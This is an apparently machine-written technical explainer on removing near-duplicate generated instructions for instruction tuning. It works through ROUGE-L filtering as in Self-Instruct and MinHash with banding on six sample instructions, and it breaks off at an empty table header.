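# Removing near-duplicates from generated instructions by lexical overlap and embedding similarity

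## Near-duplicates in pools of generated instructions

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests rather than just continue text. Models trained only on ordinary text handle requests badly. *Self-Instruct* (2023), a paper whose method several later projects adopted, reports that the original GPT-3 usually answered requests with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. To tune such a model, a developer collects examples that each pair an instruction (a request in natural language) with a response, then adjusts the model until it tends to produce the response when given the instruction.

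Some instructions also come with an input, such as a paragraph to summarise. The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. "Write an essay about school safety" is complete on its own, but a developer can also store it as "write an essay about the following topic", with "school safety" as the input.

Writing instructions by hand is expensive, and people tend to think of the same popular tasks, so many developers have a language model generate a pool of instructions instead. Such pools contain many near-duplicates, which are instructions that are not identical to another one but are so similar to it that they add little to training. Removing them requires a measure of how similar two instructions are. The common measures compare either the words themselves (lexical overlap) or vectors that a neural network computes from the text so that similar meanings lie close together (embeddings).

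### How a model writes new instructions

The usual method starts with a small set of seed examples, which the model expands into a large collection over many rounds. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, calls this seed expansion.

*Self-Instruct* started with 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each prompt opened with the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", listed eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ended with "Task 9:" so that the model would continue the list. Six of the eight came from the seeds, and the other two came from the model's earlier output, which the researchers mixed in for variety. New instructions that passed a set of filters joined the pool and could appear as examples in later prompts. The process ended with 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed.

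### Why the output repeats

A model imitates the examples in its prompt, so seed examples that cover a narrow range of tasks lead to a similarly narrow pool of instructions. *Self-Instruct* notes that coding examples make the model more likely to generate further coding tasks. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) found that a version of Self-Instruct adapted to mathematics produced instructions clustered around a few verbs, such as "Calculate".

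Generated instructions can be extremely repetitive when nothing in the prompt varies the output. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model write 10,000 requests from such a prompt. One request, for a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice* focusing on how the relationship between Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy develops, appeared word for word 267 times. Three close variants appeared 258, 114 and 105 times, so the four versions made up more than 7% of the pool. They reported an overall repetition rate of 45.7%, which fell to 0.7% when each prompt named a different persona, such as a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, and asked the model to guess what that person might request.

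Models also converge on the same ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They were re-examining *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which described 25 models' answers to a similar prompt as two clusters. Their criticism seems fair, because they also found a long tail of rarer comparisons and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, but they do not dispute that the answers are concentrated.

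Preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, is part of the explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators tend to favour answers that an untuned model already rates as likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The tuning therefore pulls the model further towards conventional text. Repetitive training data can have the same effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites researchers who traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its training data. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that some models, on some datasets, give output more varied than the data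 they are meant to match.

Many generation runs send each prompt separately, so the model has no record of what it has already written. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation each time. By their embedding measure, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The same procedure gave 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between subjects is large. Repetition also depends on the model. On the packaging task, a similarity filter rejected 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's candidates and 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. *VISA* (2026), which generates instructions about images, warns of a similar drift toward repetition when a simple planner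 keeps drawing similar combinations of constraints.

New instructions also become more similar to each other when they are generated from earlier output. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) built command-line tasks by rewriting earlier generated tasks over 15 rounds. The median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464, on a scale where 1 means identical. The mix of subjects stayed broad, so a developer who checked only the subjects would have missed the change. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, describe a related drift in content, in which a model without steering writes too many tasks of the sort it can already do. When they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, the wording became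 more varied, but the instructions did not reliably become more useful for training.

### Kinds of sameness

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) sorts the redundant items in web data roughly by how hard they are to find. The easiest are items that look identical to a person. Next are items with the same content in another form, such as a sentence with some words swapped for synonyms. The hardest are separate items that carry nearly the same information, such as photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks. Generated instructions need a finer list, again with the easiest first.

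- An exact copy repeats the whole text, like the 267 identical requests about *Pride and Prejudice*. Even exact copies need some care when the pool stores inputs separately, because "answer the following question" can stand above any number of different questions.
- A near-verbatim copy differs by a few words or by punctuation. Two of the four *Pride and Prejudice* requests differ only in that one puts the title in quotation marks and the other puts it between asterisks.
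- A slot variant keeps the sentence frame and changes the names, objects or numbers in it. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, gives "Apply X formatting to column Y" as an example of such a frame.
- A paraphrase makes the same request in different words.
- Two instructions can share an underlying task although both the wording and the details differ. What counts as the same task depends on the dataset. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, reduces each item to a tool, an object and an action, and rejects a new item if an accepted one has the same three.
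- Phrasing habits spread over the whole pool without making any two items duplicates. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied the names Elara and Elias, which recur in stories that may have nothing else in common. To find a habit of this kind, a developer has to count across the pool, since comparing items two at a time will not reveal it.

### Six sample instructions

The following six instructions serve as test cases for every method in the later sections.

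1. "Write a short story about a dragon who is afraid of fire."
2. "Write a short story about a dragon who is scared of fire."
3. "Write a short story about a robot who is afraid of water."
4. "Compose a brief tale whose hero is a dragon that dreads flames."
5. "List three reasons to invest in bonds."
6. "List three reasons not to invest in bonds."

As a rough test, two instructions are duplicates if a good response to one would also be a good response to the other. Any story that answers (1) also answers (2), so a careful person would delete (2). The same story answers (4), so most people would delete (4) too, even though "dragon" is the only content word it shares with (1). Someone who wants the model to handle varied phrasing might keep (4).

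Instructions (5) and (6) should both stay in the pool. They differ by a single word, as (1) and (2) do, but here that word reverses the request, so a list of reasons to buy bonds is a wrong answer to (6).

People would disagree most about (3). It has the same frame as (1) and nearly the same idea, a character who fears one of the elements, and a pool with 500 such stories would be a poor use of a budget. But a story about the dragon would not work as a response to (3), and the ideas differ somewhat, since a dragon that fears fire is a joke and a robot has good reason to fear water. Both views are reasonable, and the right choice depends on how many such variants the pool already holds and what the data is for.

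Some projects make slot variants on purpose. *FineInstructions* (2026) filled 4.3 million templates with material from documents to produce about 1.08 billion instructions, an average of about 250 per template. A filter that deleted every slot variant would remove most of these instructions. The developers instead measured each template's share of the total and found that none exceeded 0.09%.

Data for function calling, in which a model turns a request into a command to another program, has a similar need. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses stock prices as its running example, with requests such as "How much is Apple stock worth?" and "How much is Intel stock today?" A model has to extract the company's name correctly for any company and any phrasing, so it helps to vary both. *CUA-Gym* takes a middle position and allows at most three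 instances of a template per application. Lingo and Chhajer argue that rewording adds little for a classifier that learns to tell concepts apart, because 1,000 paraphrases of 50 concepts still teach it only 50 categories.

A similarity score cannot settle this question. The developer has to decide which kinds of sameness are unwanted before choosing a measure.

### The greedy filter and its two errors

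Most of the methods in the later sections can run inside the same simple procedure, a greedy filter. It needs a similarity measure *s* and a threshold *t*, and it works as follows:

1. Put the first instruction in the kept set *K*.
2. Take the next instruction *x* and compute its similarity to every instruction in *K*.
3. Keep *x* if the highest of these similarities is below *t*, that is, if max *s*(*x*, *k*) < *t* over all *k* in *K*. Otherwise delete it.
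4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no instructions are left.

The procedure can run during generation or afterwards on the finished pool. It is easy to implement, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of instructions kept. A filter that keeps 52,445 instructions has made about 1.4 billion comparisons among those instructions alone.

Lingo and Chhajer point out that the result also depends on the order in which the instructions arrive. Suppose (1) scores above the threshold when compared with (3), which shares its frame, and with (4), which shares its meaning, but (3) and (4) score below it when compared with each other. If (1) comes first, the filter keeps it and deletes the other two. If (3) and (4) come first, the filter keeps both and deletes (1).

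A filter can make two kinds of error. A missed duplicate is a near-duplicate that the filter keeps, as when it keeps both (1) and (4). A wrong deletion is a distinct and useful instruction that the filter removes, as when it removes (6) for resembling (5). Whether removing (3) is an error depends on the purpose of the data, so two developers can run the same filter on the same pool and count different numbers of errors. On the six samples, a developer who wants (3) removed should end with three instructions, a yield (the share kept) of 50%, while one who wants it kept should end with four, or 67%.

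A missed duplicate costs money, because the developer pays for a response and for training on it, and it gives one request extra weight. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) reports redundancy in the Ling models' synthetic data, especially in code, and a risk that the model would overfit to the repeated patterns. Wrong deletions are harder to notice than missed duplicates, because someone reading the finished pool can't see what was deleted unless the developer keeps a log.

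Lowering the threshold deletes more instructions, which leaves fewer duplicates but causes more wrong deletions. How good this tradeoff can be depends on how the measure ranks the pairs. If (5) and (6) score as more alike than (1) and (4), any threshold low enough to delete (4) as a duplicate of (1) will also delete (6).

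## Filtering by ROUGE-L, as in Self-Instruct

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE* to grade automatic summaries against human-written ones. *Self-Instruct* used it instead to compare each new instruction with those already in the pool, and many later projects copied the filter and its threshold of 0.7.

### Computing the score

A subsequence of a text is any selection of its words in their original order, with or without gaps. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest selection that both contain. For samples (1) and (2), the LCS is "write a short story about a dragon who is of fire", which leaves out only "afraid" and "scared".

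Checking every selection would be slow, since a 12-word instruction has 4,096 of them. Programs fill in a table instead. For two texts *X* and *Y*, let *c*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the LCS of the first *i* words of *X* and the first *j* words of *Y*. Three rules give every entry:

- If *i* or *j* is 0, then *c*(*i*, *j*) = 0.
- If word *i* of *X* is the same as word *j* of *Y*, then *c*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1.
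- Otherwise, *c*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *c*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *c*(*i*, *j* − 1).

Here is the table for the two instructions about bonds, with (5) down the side and (6) along the top. It omits the row and column of zeros.

| | list | three | reasons | not | to | invest | in | bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **list** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **three** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
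| **reasons** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **to** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **invest** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **in** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **bonds** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The word "not" matches nothing in (5), so its column repeats the one before it. The bottom right cell holds the answer of 7 words, which is all of (5).

A longer text has more chances to match, so the score has to take length into account. If *X* has *m* words and *Y* has *n*, Lin defines recall as *R* = LCS / *m* and precision as *P* = LCS / *n*, and combines them into an F-score:

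*F* = (1 + *β*²)*RP* / (*R* + *β*²*P*)

The constant *β* sets how much recall counts relative to precision. In summary grading, *X* is the human reference, and a grader may care mainly about how much of it the automatic summary covers. In the version of ROUGE-L for the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation of summarising systems, *β* was so large that only recall mattered.

Neither of two generated instructions is a reference for the other, so a filter needs a score that doesn't depend on which comes first. Setting *β* = 1 provides one, and the formula simplifies to

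*F* = 2 × LCS / (*m* + *n*).

All three words of "Write a story" appear in order in (1), so recall with the shorter text as *X* is 1.0, and a filter using recall would treat the two as copies. The F-score, by contrast, is 6/15, or 0.40.

### The six samples at a threshold of 0.7

The F-scores for the sample instructions are as follows. Every pair missing from the table has no words in common and scores 0.

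| Pair | Words in the LCS | Words in both texts | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5) and (6) | 7 | 15 | 0.93 |
| (1) and (2) | 11 | 24 | 0.92 |
| (1) and (3) | 10 | 24 | 0.83 |
| (2) and (3) | 9 | 24 | 0.75 |
| (1) and (4) | 3 | 24 | 0.25 |
| (2) and (4) | 3 | 24 | 0.25 |
| (3) and (4) | 2 | 24 | 0.17 |

Suppose a greedy filter with a threshold of 0.7 goes through the instructions in order. It keeps (1) and deletes (2) and (3), which score 0.92 and 0.83 against (1). It keeps (4), which scores 0.25 against (1), and (5), which shares no words with (1) or (4). It deletes (6), which scores 0.93 against (5).

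The filter therefore keeps (1), (4) and (5). It has missed a paraphrase, (4), and deleted the opposite request, (6). A developer who wants (3) removed should have been left with (1), (5) and (6). That is also a yield of 50%, so checking the yield alone would not reveal either mistake.

No other threshold fixes this. Keeping (6) requires a threshold above 0.93, and at that level the filter deletes nothing, not even (2). Deleting (4) as a duplicate of (1) requires a threshold of 0.25 or lower.

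### The filter in Self-Instruct

The pipeline in *Self-Instruct* has four steps. In the first, the model writes new instructions from the prompts described earlier. In the second, it judges whether each instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. In the third, it writes one or more instances, each with an output and, where the task needs one, an input. The model writes the input first for most tasks, but it picks the label first for classification tasks because inputs written first tended to favour one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, the model usually wrote grammatical sentences.

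In its last step, Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.7 against every instruction already there. It also removes instructions that are too long or too short, or that contain words such as "image" or "graph", which usually signal a task that a text-only model can't do. Finally, it removes exact copies of instances, and instances that pair the same input with different outputs.

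The resulting 52,445 instructions average 15.9 words, and about 22% of them are classification tasks. They have 82,439 instances in total, roughly 1.6 per instruction. Generating the dataset cost about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each, and judged that 92% described a valid task but only 54% were valid in every field. A similarity filter doesn't fix invalid fields, since an instruction can differ from all the others and still have a wrong answer.

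The researchers measured how much the generated instructions differed from the 175 seeds by finding each one's highest ROUGE-L score against them. They concluded that many had little overlap with the seeds. *REFINE-AF* (2025) repeated the comparison on instructions generated with smaller models and reached a similar conclusion.

This is weaker evidence of novelty than it may appear, because the seeds were in the pool from the start and the filter had already rejected any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against one of them. The comparison also uses the same measure as the filter. If (1) were a seed, (4) would count as a new instruction with little overlap, even though both ask for the same story.

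An appendix to the paper gives some idea of how much overlap is normal. It matches each seed with the most similar instruction in each of two test sets. The average score was 0.21 for SuperNI, a benchmark of standard language-processing tasks, and 0.34 for a set of 252 instructions that the researchers wrote to reflect practical uses. The paraphrase (4) scores 0.25 against (1), which is below the second average, so its score doesn't distinguish it from ordinary overlap.

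### The score variant and the choice of 0.7

*Self-Instruct* refers only to "ROUGE-L similarity" and doesn't specify recall, precision or the F-score. The code released by Stanford Alpaca, which adapted the method to tune Meta's LLaMA model, uses the F-score with *β* = 1 and deletes an instruction only if its highest score is above 0.7. It also turns off stemming, which would reduce "killed" and "kill" to the same form. As a result, Lin's example sentences "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman" share three words out of four and score 0.75.

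The code compares only the instruction field, so two requests to "summarise the following paragraph" score 1.0 even if the paragraphs differ. This wastes more generated text in Stanford Alpaca's pipeline than it might elsewhere, because the model writes the instruction, input and output together, and each deletion discards a finished example.

The score also depends on how punctuation is handled. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for an implementation that imitates a widely used ROUGE package, states that the default is to replace every character other than letters and digits with a space. This helps with the two *Pride and Prejudice* requests, which differ only in quotation marks and asterisks and so become identical. But it also removes mathematical operators, so "Solve x + 3 = 5" and "Solve x − 3 = 5" both become "solve x 3 5" and score 1.0, even though they are different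 problems.

*Self-Instruct* gives no reason for setting the threshold at 0.7 and doesn't compare it with other values. Most later projects kept it. In *Ensemble-Instruct*, Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023) generated data with much smaller models and changed the number of examples in each prompt to 24 for tasks that need an input and 10 for tasks that don't, but they kept the 0.7 rule unchanged.

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same threshold to mathematics problems, citing earlier work. It also changed the prompt so that a quarter of the examples came from the seeds and three quarters from earlier output, roughly the reverse of the original mix. The threshold would have been worth testing again, because the new mix might make repetition more likely and because a single number matters more in a mathematics problem than in a general instruction.

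CAMEL-AI's *camel.datagen.self_instruct.filter package*, the documentation for a library that generates instructions, lists 0.7 as the default threshold for the library's ROUGE filter, so a developer can use that threshold without choosing it. CAMEL-AI also made the mix of six human and two generated examples a default.

A few projects departed from the 0.7 threshold. *WorldGPT* (2024), which generated instructions involving images, video and audio, raised it to 0.8 because early experiments showed that instructions with similar wording often came with very different media. It also tried comparing the media directly with CLIP, a neural network that represents images and text as vectors, but dropped this because it took a lot of computation and didn't noticeably improve the selection. The reasoning for the higher threshold seems sound, and it also applies to plain text. When more of a task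 lies outside the field being compared, a high score is weaker evidence of duplication, so the threshold should be higher. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) raised the threshold to 0.85 because 0.7 discarded about half of what the model generated.

On the six samples, a threshold of 0.8 gives the same result as 0.7. At 0.85, the filter keeps the robot story but still deletes (6) and keeps (4).

### How length, function words and word order move the score

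Changing one word lowers the ROUGE-L score more for short instructions than for long ones. If two instructions both have *n* words and differ in one of them, the score is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.67 for three words, 0.92 for twelve and 0.98 for fifty. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter keeps both "Name a fruit" and "Name one fruit", which are the same request. Two 16-word instructions, close to the average length in *Self-Instruct*, need to differ in at least five words for the filter to keep both, and two 50-word instructions need to differ in at least 16.

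Inserting a word lowers the score even less than replacing one. Adding "not" to an instruction of *n* words gives a score of 2*n*/(2*n* + 1), which is above 0.7 for any instruction of two or more words and rises with length. A filter set at 0.7 will therefore delete the negated version of almost any instruction it has kept, if "not" is the only change.

Large differences in length have the opposite effect. The LCS can't be longer than the shorter text, so the score can't exceed 2*m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the length of the shorter text and *n* that of the longer. If one instruction is less than about 54% as long as the other, the score can't reach 0.7, whatever the wording. Adding "Keep it under 300 words and give it a happy ending" to (1) lengthens it from 12 words to 23. The longer version contains all of (1) but scores only 0.69 against it, so the filter keeps both.

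Stanford Alpaca's developers had a similar problem. According to a comment in their code, the model tended to add "write a program" to existing instructions, which produced many such instructions and left it unclear whether the answer should be a program or its result. They wrote a separate rule that deletes any instruction beginning with those words. ROUGE-L would have caught only some of these cases. "Sort the given list" and "Write a program to sort the given list" score 0.67, while adding the same prefix to a ten-word instruction gives 0.83.

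Function words such as "a", "of" and "who" also raise scores, because they count as much as any other word and appear in nearly every sentence. "Write a short story about a senator who is accused of fraud" shares nine words in order with (1), six of them function words, and scores 0.75. A filter at 0.7 would delete it, even though (1) asks for a story about a dragon. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, objects to MinHash, another measure of lexical overlap, for a reason that applies equally to ROUGE-L. Prompts written by a language model often follow the same sentence pattern but differ in important details, so a filter that compares wording may delete prompts with distinct meanings.

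A developer could remove function words before scoring. Sample (1) then becomes "write short story dragon afraid fire" and (3) becomes "write short story robot afraid water". They share four of six words and score 0.67, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 keeps the robot story, while it still removes (2), which scores 0.83. But many standard lists of function words include "not", and removing it would make (5) and (6) identical, so the developer would need to take negations off the list first. Removing function words also doesn't help catch the paraphrase (4), which would share only "dragon" with (1) and score 0.15.

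The filter can also miss duplicates that have the same words in a different order. "Explain how vaccines work for a child of six" and "For a child of six, explain how vaccines work" contain the same nine words. The LCS can include either the five words about the child or the four about vaccines, but not both, so the score is 0.56 and the filter keeps both instructions. Lin acknowledges this limitation with the example "the gunman police killed", which scores 0.5 against "police killed the gunman". "The gunman kill police" gets the same score, even though it reverses who did what.

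Lin also points out that ROUGE-L ignores gaps between matching words. Four matching words in a row count the same as four scattered among unrelated ones. A variant called ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches. In Lin's example, two seven-word sequences both score 0.57 under ROUGE-L, but under ROUGE-W the one with consecutive matches stays at 0.57 and the one with scattered matches drops to 0.29. ROUGE-W would give pairs with scattered matches, such as (1) and (4), even lower scores, so it would help with accidental overlap but make paraphrases even harder to find.

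### The cost of comparing every pair

A pool of 50,000 kept instructions contains 50,000 × 49,999 / 2 pairs, or about 1.25 billion. If each instruction has 16 words, each pair needs a table of 256 cells, for a total of about 320 billion cells. At 20,000 comparisons a second, a plausible speed for plain Python on one processor core, comparing every pair would take about 17 hours, or a little over an hour if the program divided the work perfectly among 16 cores.

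Rejected instructions add comparisons too. If half of all candidates fail, the filter has also compared 50,000 rejected instructions against a pool that held 25,000 on average, which doubles the total to about 2.5 billion comparisons. A program can avoid some of these by stopping at the first match above the threshold, but it still has to compare every instruction it keeps against the entire pool.

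Stanford Alpaca's code splits each instruction into words only once, then scores every new instruction against all the kept ones, spreading the work over 16 processes. For each new instruction it keeps, but not for those it deletes, the code also stores the ten most similar instructions with their scores and the average score against the whole pool.

A developer who doesn't need those scores can skip most of the tables. The limit on length rules out some pairs. Lin gives another limit, which is that ROUGE-L can never exceed the F-score for words shared in any order. Samples (1) and (4) share four words when order is ignored ("a" twice, "is" and "dragon"), so their ROUGE-L score can't be above 0.33, and the program doesn't need to compute it. These checks don't change the filter's decisions and are much faster than filling in a table. However, the program still has to check every pair at least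 once, and a pool of 500,000 instructions has about 125 billion pairs.

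## Filtering by MinHash

MinHash finds texts that share many short runs of words, without comparing every pair. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) introduced it for web pages and tested it on more than 30 million pages from AltaVista, an early search engine. Developers of training data still use it mainly on web pages, and most published settings suit texts of several hundred words. The same settings miss most near-duplicates among instructions of 10 or 20 words.

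### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A program first normalises each text so that differences in formatting don't affect the comparison. It usually converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation and reduces each run of spaces to a single space. As with ROUGE-L, mathematical operators should stay in.

The program then cuts the text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words or characters. The three-word shingles of (5) are "list three reasons", "three reasons to", "reasons to invest", "to invest in" and "invest in bonds". A text of *n* words has *n* − *w* + 1 shingles of *w* words.

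Most programs treat the shingles as a set and ignore repeats. For example, "A rose is a rose is a rose" has five four-word shingles, but only three distinct ones. Broder also describes a version that numbers the repeats. Because instructions are short, they rarely repeat a three-word shingle, and this choice makes little difference.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets *A* and *B*, which Broder calls resemblance, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

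*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

With three-word shingles, the sample instructions score as follows. Every pair missing from the table scores 0.

| Pair | Shared shingles | Distinct shingles | *J* | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) and (2) | 7 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| (1) and (3) | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| (5) and (6) | 3 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.93 |
| (2) and (3) | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1) and (4) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.25 |

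A greedy filter that used these exact scores with a threshold of 0.4 would delete (2) and (3) and keep both instructions about bonds. For a developer who wants (3) removed, its only mistake would be keeping the paraphrase (4), and ROUGE-L would do worse at any threshold.

### Signatures

MinHash summarises each set of shingles as a short list of numbers, called a signature, from which a program can estimate *J*.

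MinHash relies on the fact that when the shingles of two instructions are put in random order, the probability that both instructions have the same first shingle is *J*. Suppose the 13 distinct shingles of (1) and (2) are shuffled. Each is equally likely to come first. If the first is one of the seven that both instructions contain, it is the first shingle of both. If it is one of the six that only one instruction contains, the other instruction's first shingle must be different. The probability of a match is therefore 7/13, which is *J*. The same reasoning works for any two sets, since |*A* ∩ *B*| of the |*A* ∪ *B*| equally likely outcomes produce a match.

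Shuffling every shingle in a large pool would be slow, so programs use a hash function instead. It turns each shingle into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same shingle. The smallest number in a set then plays the part of the first shingle in the shuffle. Here are made-up values from three hash functions for (5) and (6), with small numbers to make them easy to read:

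| Shingle | In | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list three reasons | both | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| to invest in | both | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| invest in bonds | both | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| three reasons to | (5) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| reasons to invest | (5) | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| three reasons not | (6) | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| reasons not to | (6) | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| not to invest | (6) | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest values form the signatures, which are 1, 1 and 2 for (5) and 1, 2 and 1 for (6). The signatures agree in one position out of three, which gives an estimate of 0.33 for a true *J* of 0.375.

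Three hashes are too few for a reliable estimate. Each hash matches with probability *J*, so its result (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) has a variance of *J*(1 − *J*). Averaging *m* independent hashes divides the variance by *m*, so the standard error of the estimate is

√(*J*(1 − *J*) / *m*).

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, uses 64 hashes, which gives a standard error of 0.0625 at *J* = 0.5. Halving this error would take four times as many hashes. Broder's original scheme differed slightly by keeping the several smallest values from a single ordering. He considered 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough.

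Signatures save a lot of space for long documents. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, describes a 50,000-byte document whose shingles take up 200,000 bytes even in compact form, while a 1,000-byte signature usually estimates *J* to within a few percent. But signatures save no space for instructions. A 16-word instruction has only 14 three-word shingles, so a signature of 112 numbers is eight times as long as the set it summarises, and a program might as well compute *J* exactly. Signatures are still worth using on instructions because they make banding possible.

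### Banding

Banding picks out the pairs that are likely to be similar, so that the program can ignore the rest. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* hashes and files the text under the contents of each band. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every hash in at least one band. The probability of this follows in four steps:

1. The texts agree on all *r* hashes of a given band with probability *J*^*r*.
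2. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *J*^*r*.
3. They differ somewhere in every band with probability (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*.
4. They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − *J*^*r*)^*b*.

This last figure is the catch probability. Plotted against *J*, it forms an S-shaped curve that stays near 0, rises steeply and then levels off near 1. *Finding Similar Items* gives (1/*b*)^(1/*r*) as the approximate value of *J* at which the curve rises steeply.

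*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used 14 bands of 8 hashes to filter web pages in more than 1,000 languages. It kept one page from each group of matches and recorded the group's size, which it later used to decide how often to repeat the page in training. The settings came from FineWeb, an earlier English dataset. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, lists the probability of catching a pair as 56% at *J* = 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The probability reaches 50% at about 0.68. RefinedWeb, another web dataset, used 450 bands of 20, which gives a steeper curve (about 30% at 0.7 and over 99% at 0.8) but takes 9,000 hashes per page instead of 112.

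Some pairs become candidates by chance, so many pipelines check them before deleting anything. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares the full signatures and requires an estimated similarity above 0.8. *SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact *J* and requires at least 0.80. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exact check with a threshold of 0.95 for pairs of training examples, and 0.80 when one of the pair comes from a test set, where a missed match would do more harm. These checks remove false matches but can't recover pairs that never became candidates.

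MinHash also works inside a greedy filter. The program looks up each new instruction's bands in an index of the instructions kept so far, compares the new instruction only with those that share a band, and adds its bands to the index if the filter keeps it.

### Why settings for documents fail on short instructions

With 14 bands of 8, MinHash has about a 9% chance of catching (1) and (2), even though they differ by one word and mean the same thing. This probability is an average over many choices of hash functions, and any single run either catches the pair or misses it. Penedo and colleagues also used five-word shingles, which lower *J* for this pair to 5/11, or 0.45, and the chance of catching it to about 2.5%.

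As Broder points out, changing one word affects every shingle that contains it, which means up to *w* shingles. A web page has hundreds of others, but an instruction doesn't. If two texts of *n* words differ in one word, and that word is at least *w* words from either end, then

*J* = (*n* − 2*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

With five-word shingles, a 500-word page with one changed word has a Jaccard similarity *J* of 0.98 with the original. For a 16-word instruction, *J* is only 7/17, or 0.41, and 14 bands of 8 hashes catch the pair about 1% of the time. ROUGE-L for the same pair is 15/16, or 0.94. A second changed word can reduce *J* to 2/22, or 0.09, while ROUGE-L falls to 0.88. A text needs at least 49 words with five-word shingles, or 29 with three-word shingles, to keep *J* at 0.8 or above after one word in the middle changes.

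The position of the change also matters. The last word of an instruction belongs to only one shingle, so changing it in a 16-word instruction leaves *J* at 11/13, or 0.85. The filter then has about a 99% chance of catching the pair, compared with 1% for a change in the middle. ROUGE-L scores the two cases the same. MinHash's sensitivity to position is a serious problem for generated instructions because many frames put the topic at the end, as in "write an essay about" followed by a subject. A MinHash filter may delete nearly all of these slot variants and keep nearly all of those with the topic in the middle.

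An instruction with fewer than *w* words has no shingles. In the procedure in *Finding Similar Items*, every signature starts out filled with infinities, which the program replaces as it reads the shingles. Two texts without shingles keep all their infinities, so they appear identical. A filter that doesn't handle this case could delete "Tell jokes" as a duplicate of "Define entropy". *UltraData-Code* (2026), a code dataset, avoids the problem by building signatures only for files of at least five tokens.

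Other projects exclude short texts. Son, Kim and Lee (2026), in *SEDD*, discarded documents under 200 characters before testing their MinHash software. *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia* (2014), which applied MinHash to single sentences, discarded those with fewer than 75 character shingles. Either rule would exclude all six sample instructions.

Long texts have the opposite problem, because slot variants score highly when their shared frame is long. Son and colleagues illustrate duplicates with two such variants, news articles that open with the same paragraph about profit margins but name different companies, Synovis Life Technologies and Helen of Troy. *Fine-T2I*'s objection that MinHash deletes prompts with a common template therefore applies most to long prompts.

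### Shorter shingles and character shingles

A changed word affects fewer shingles when they are shorter, so shorter shingles raise the similarity scores of short instructions. They also make unrelated texts look more alike. *Finding Similar Items* recommends making shingles long enough that any particular one is unlikely to appear in a given document, and suggests five characters for emails and nine for research articles.

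The exact values of *J* for four pairs of sample instructions are as follows, with spaces counted as characters:

| Pair | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | 3 characters | 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
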